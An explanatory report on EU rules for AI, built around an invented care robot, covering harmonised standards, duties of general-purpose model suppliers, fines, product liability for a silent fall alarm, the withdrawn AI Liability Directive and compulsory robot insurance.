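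The care robot's ranking found 90% of urgent clients in one group and 70% in the other, so it would pass if the standard on bias allowed any gap of less than 25 percentage points between groups. How large a gap is tolerable is a moral and legal question that engineering expertise does not settle.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work, although the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and meeting minutes.

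The European Commission replied in February 2026 that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical knowledge, much of it held by industry. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee. The Commission reviews each standard before giving it legal effect, and Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. Anyone can comment on the drafts during public consultation. According to a questionnaire from the committee's own inclusiveness group, more than half of the committee's experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* also reports that the consumer group ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

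The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) is strongest on control of the final text. It is weaker on who writes the text, because the Commission admitted that it has no official statistics on the experts' backgrounds. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission pointed to a code of conduct that makes transparency mandatory, but under the same code, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information missing from the official minutes.

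In March 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, as Euronews (2024) reported. The Commission says the ruling applies only to standards with legal effect, not to drafts or minutes. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in April 2026 that the Court had not decided that point. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

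The critics are right about transparency, since publishing the experts' employers would take little effort and would let outsiders test the claim that industry dominates. But a standard does not settle questions of rights, because meeting it creates a presumption of compliance only with the AI Act. A court could still find that a ranking with a gap of 20 points breaches the GDPR or discriminates unlawfully.

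### What the model supplier owes the company

The company licenses the language model for its planner from another firm, which has some of the facts the company needs for its documentation. Article 53 of the AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give the firms that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties. This information includes the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, the inputs it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data.

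Suppliers must also document their training and testing for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Suppliers of free, open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The supplier must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

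None of these duties requires the supplier to test its model on stroke patients' speech or on medicine reminders, so the company has to do that itself. Its contract should also require the supplier to give notice before changing or withdrawing a model, since a change could invalidate the company's tests.

The 2025 Code of Practice gives suppliers a voluntary way to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the transparency chapter, a supplier should normally respond within 14 days when a firm like the care robot's company requests information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must show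 in its own way that it meets them.

Unlike a harmonised standard, the code creates no presumption of conformity. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards for general-purpose models.

The safety chapter's eighth commitment, analysed in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), requires signatories to assign four tasks within their organisations: owning each risk, supporting and monitoring that work, overseeing it, and providing assurance. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

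### Fines on paper

The Commission has been able to fine model suppliers since 2 August 2026. National authorities enforce most of the other rules.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and disclosure | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
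| Duties for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% |

The higher figure is usually the limit, but when national authorities fine small and medium-sized firms, the lower one applies. If the care robot's company is small and has a turnover of €20 million, it could be fined at most €600,000 for a faulty ranking. As under the GDPR, member states decide whether authorities can fine the city.

The AI Omnibus strengthened the Commission's AI Office, which now has sole authority over certain systems built on general-purpose models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists the Office's powers to inspect companies, accept binding commitments and impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover while a breach continues. The care robot probably stays under a national authority because its maker did not develop the model it runs on.

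No authority appears to have announced a fine under the AI Act by 5 December 2026. The European AI Board, which brings together the member states, discussed enforcement priorities and recent incidents on 17 September, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026). The absence of fines is weak evidence of how well companies comply, because the high-risk duties have not begun and the power to fine model suppliers is only four months old. The GDPR, by contrast, has already led to fines of hundreds of millions of euros.

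### Who pays for an injury

Fines go to public funds, so an injured client needs a separate claim for compensation. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, even without proof of fault. It treats software as a product, whether the software runs in a robot or a data centre. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a robot is still liable for the robot.

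The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old directive covered only products marketed before that day, so neither directive would have covered products marketed on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to include them.

Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If a faulty update erases a client's family photographs from the robot, she can claim the cost of recovering them. If the update sends the photographs to a stranger without destroying them, she has to rely on the GDPR.

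A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must take into account the needs of the product's intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. If the robot learns to treat a client's long silences as naps and then fails to respond to a stroke, the company cannot escape liability just by saying the robot taught itself. One of the directive's recitals says that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

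Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within their control, and they keep control for as long as they can send updates. A company may therefore remain responsible for a connected robot for years. It can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence.

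In 2017, Parliament wanted a robot's trainer to bear more responsibility, but the new directive doesn't mention trainers. Care workers who correct the robot daily are not its manufacturers, so the directive doesn't make them liable to the client. The model supplier can be liable alongside the company if a defect in the model made the robot defective. The client can then claim the full amount from either and leave the two to divide it between them.

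Member states must write the directive's rules into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a client may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

### A silent alarm and a missing log

In this invented case, the company sells a robot in March 2027. One night a client falls, breaks her hip and lies on the floor for nine hours. The robot does not call for help, and its log has no entries between midnight and six.

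The robot did not cause the fall, so the client cannot claim for the broken hip. She can claim for the further harm the delay caused, such as pressure sores and kidney damage from dehydration.

| What the client must prove | Evidence she can get herself | What the company may have to hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Hospital records | Usually nothing |
| A defect | The emergency line's records, which show no call, and the manual, which promises fall detection | Fall-detection tests, reports of other missed falls, the update history and any surviving logs |
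| A link between the two | A doctor's opinion on the effects of nine hours on the floor | Records of how quickly alarms normally bring help |

A claimant first has to give the court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company cannot refuse simply because the material is secret, but the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read them. The court can also require the company to present a technical log in a form that the claimant and her lawyer can understand.

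The disclosure rule covers evidence at the company's disposal, so the reason for the gap in the log matters. There are at least three possibilities:

- The company has the entries and withholds them. The court must presume that the robot was defective.
- The law required the robot to be able to record such events, and it could not. A recital says that this also leads to a presumption of a defect.
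- The robot recorded the entries, but the company lost them or deleted them too early. The directive doesn't clearly say whether this counts as a failure to disclose, so the result may depend on the national court.

The second possibility is less helpful than it looks because the logging duty that applies to the ranking does not cover the fall alarm, and the Machinery Regulation's duty to record safety decisions applies only to certain self-evolving safety software.

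The client has other ways to establish a defect. The court must presume one if she shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm. A fall alarm that stays silent for nine hours while a person lies on the floor beside it would probably qualify, provided she can show that it was switched on. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, she need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. Missing logs strengthen her argument that she cannot prove more. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. Pressure sores, for example, are typical when an alarm fails and the person waits a long time for help.

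The company can rebut all these presumptions. For example, it might show that the client had switched off the alarm, but it may be unable to prove this without the log, so keeping good logs protects the company too. If the robot was defective, the company would owe the client full compensation even if the city's staff had ignored a warning about a flat battery, though it could try to recover part of the money from the city. The client's own carelessness, however, could reduce her compensation.

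The hardest dispute may be over how good a fall detector has to be. If 1,000 clients have a total of 20 falls a week and the detector misses 2% of them, it misses about 21 falls a year. The directive sets no acceptable rate. Courts have to consider that a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, but they may decide that nobody could expect perfection. A company will find that harder to argue if it advertised that its robot "always calls for help".

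The city may also have useful records. The directive's disclosure rule applies only to the parties to the claim, so if the client sues only the company, she can't use the rule to get records from the city, but she can ask the city for her data under the GDPR. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the harm, the defect and who was liable. Her claim generally expires ten years after the robot was marketed, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

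### The law that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that a defendant was at fault, courts would in some cases have presumed that the fault caused what the AI system did or failed to do.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Business groups had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, wanted to keep it.

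The directive's withdrawal matters little to the client with the silent alarm, because the Product Liability Directive gives her similar help with evidence and does not require fault. It matters more to a client who unfairly loses visits because of the ranking. Loneliness or a worse week is not an injury under product law, so she may have to prove under national law that the city or the company was at fault. The withdrawn directive could have helped her obtain the technical file and link the fault to her lost visits.

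She keeps the rights she had, since the proposal never became law. The Product Liability Directive leaves other claims under national law intact, and the GDPR entitles her to compensation if unlawful processing of her data harmed her. In cases of ethnic discrimination, EU law already shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once the facts suggest discrimination. The business groups were therefore right about physical injuries but wrong about many of the harms a ranking can cause.

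### What became of the 2017 insurance plan

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for certain robots, with a fund to compensate victims when no insurance covered the damage. A registration number would have linked each robot to its fund. The scheme might also have limited the liability of makers, owners and users who paid into the fund or bought insurance.

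The Product Liability Directive protects clients better in one way, because it sets no ceiling on compensation and does not let the company limit its liability by contract. But it doesn't require the company to have insurance. If the company goes bankrupt after a faulty update injures 50 clients, the clients may win their cases and still receive nothing. Member states may, but need not, use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones for such victims, preferably without public money.

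Compulsory insurance would close most of this gap at a modest price. If 10,000 robots led to five successful claims of €100,000 a year, cover would cost €50 per robot a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. Insurers might struggle to price cover for a new kind of robot with no accident history, and a small maker might be unable to get any. The city can require insurance in its purchase contract without waiting for a law.

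From 2 December 2027, the provider of the care robot's ranking must meet the AI Act's duties on documentation, quality management, conformity assessment, registration and monitoring, and the city must carry out the fundamental-rights assessment. These duties are subject to the exemption for systems already on the market. Suppliers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. The Product Liability Directive covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 and binds manufacturers through national law. Harmonised standards and the Code of Practice are voluntary, and no EU law requires the robot insurance or creates the compensation fund that Parliament suggested in 2017.
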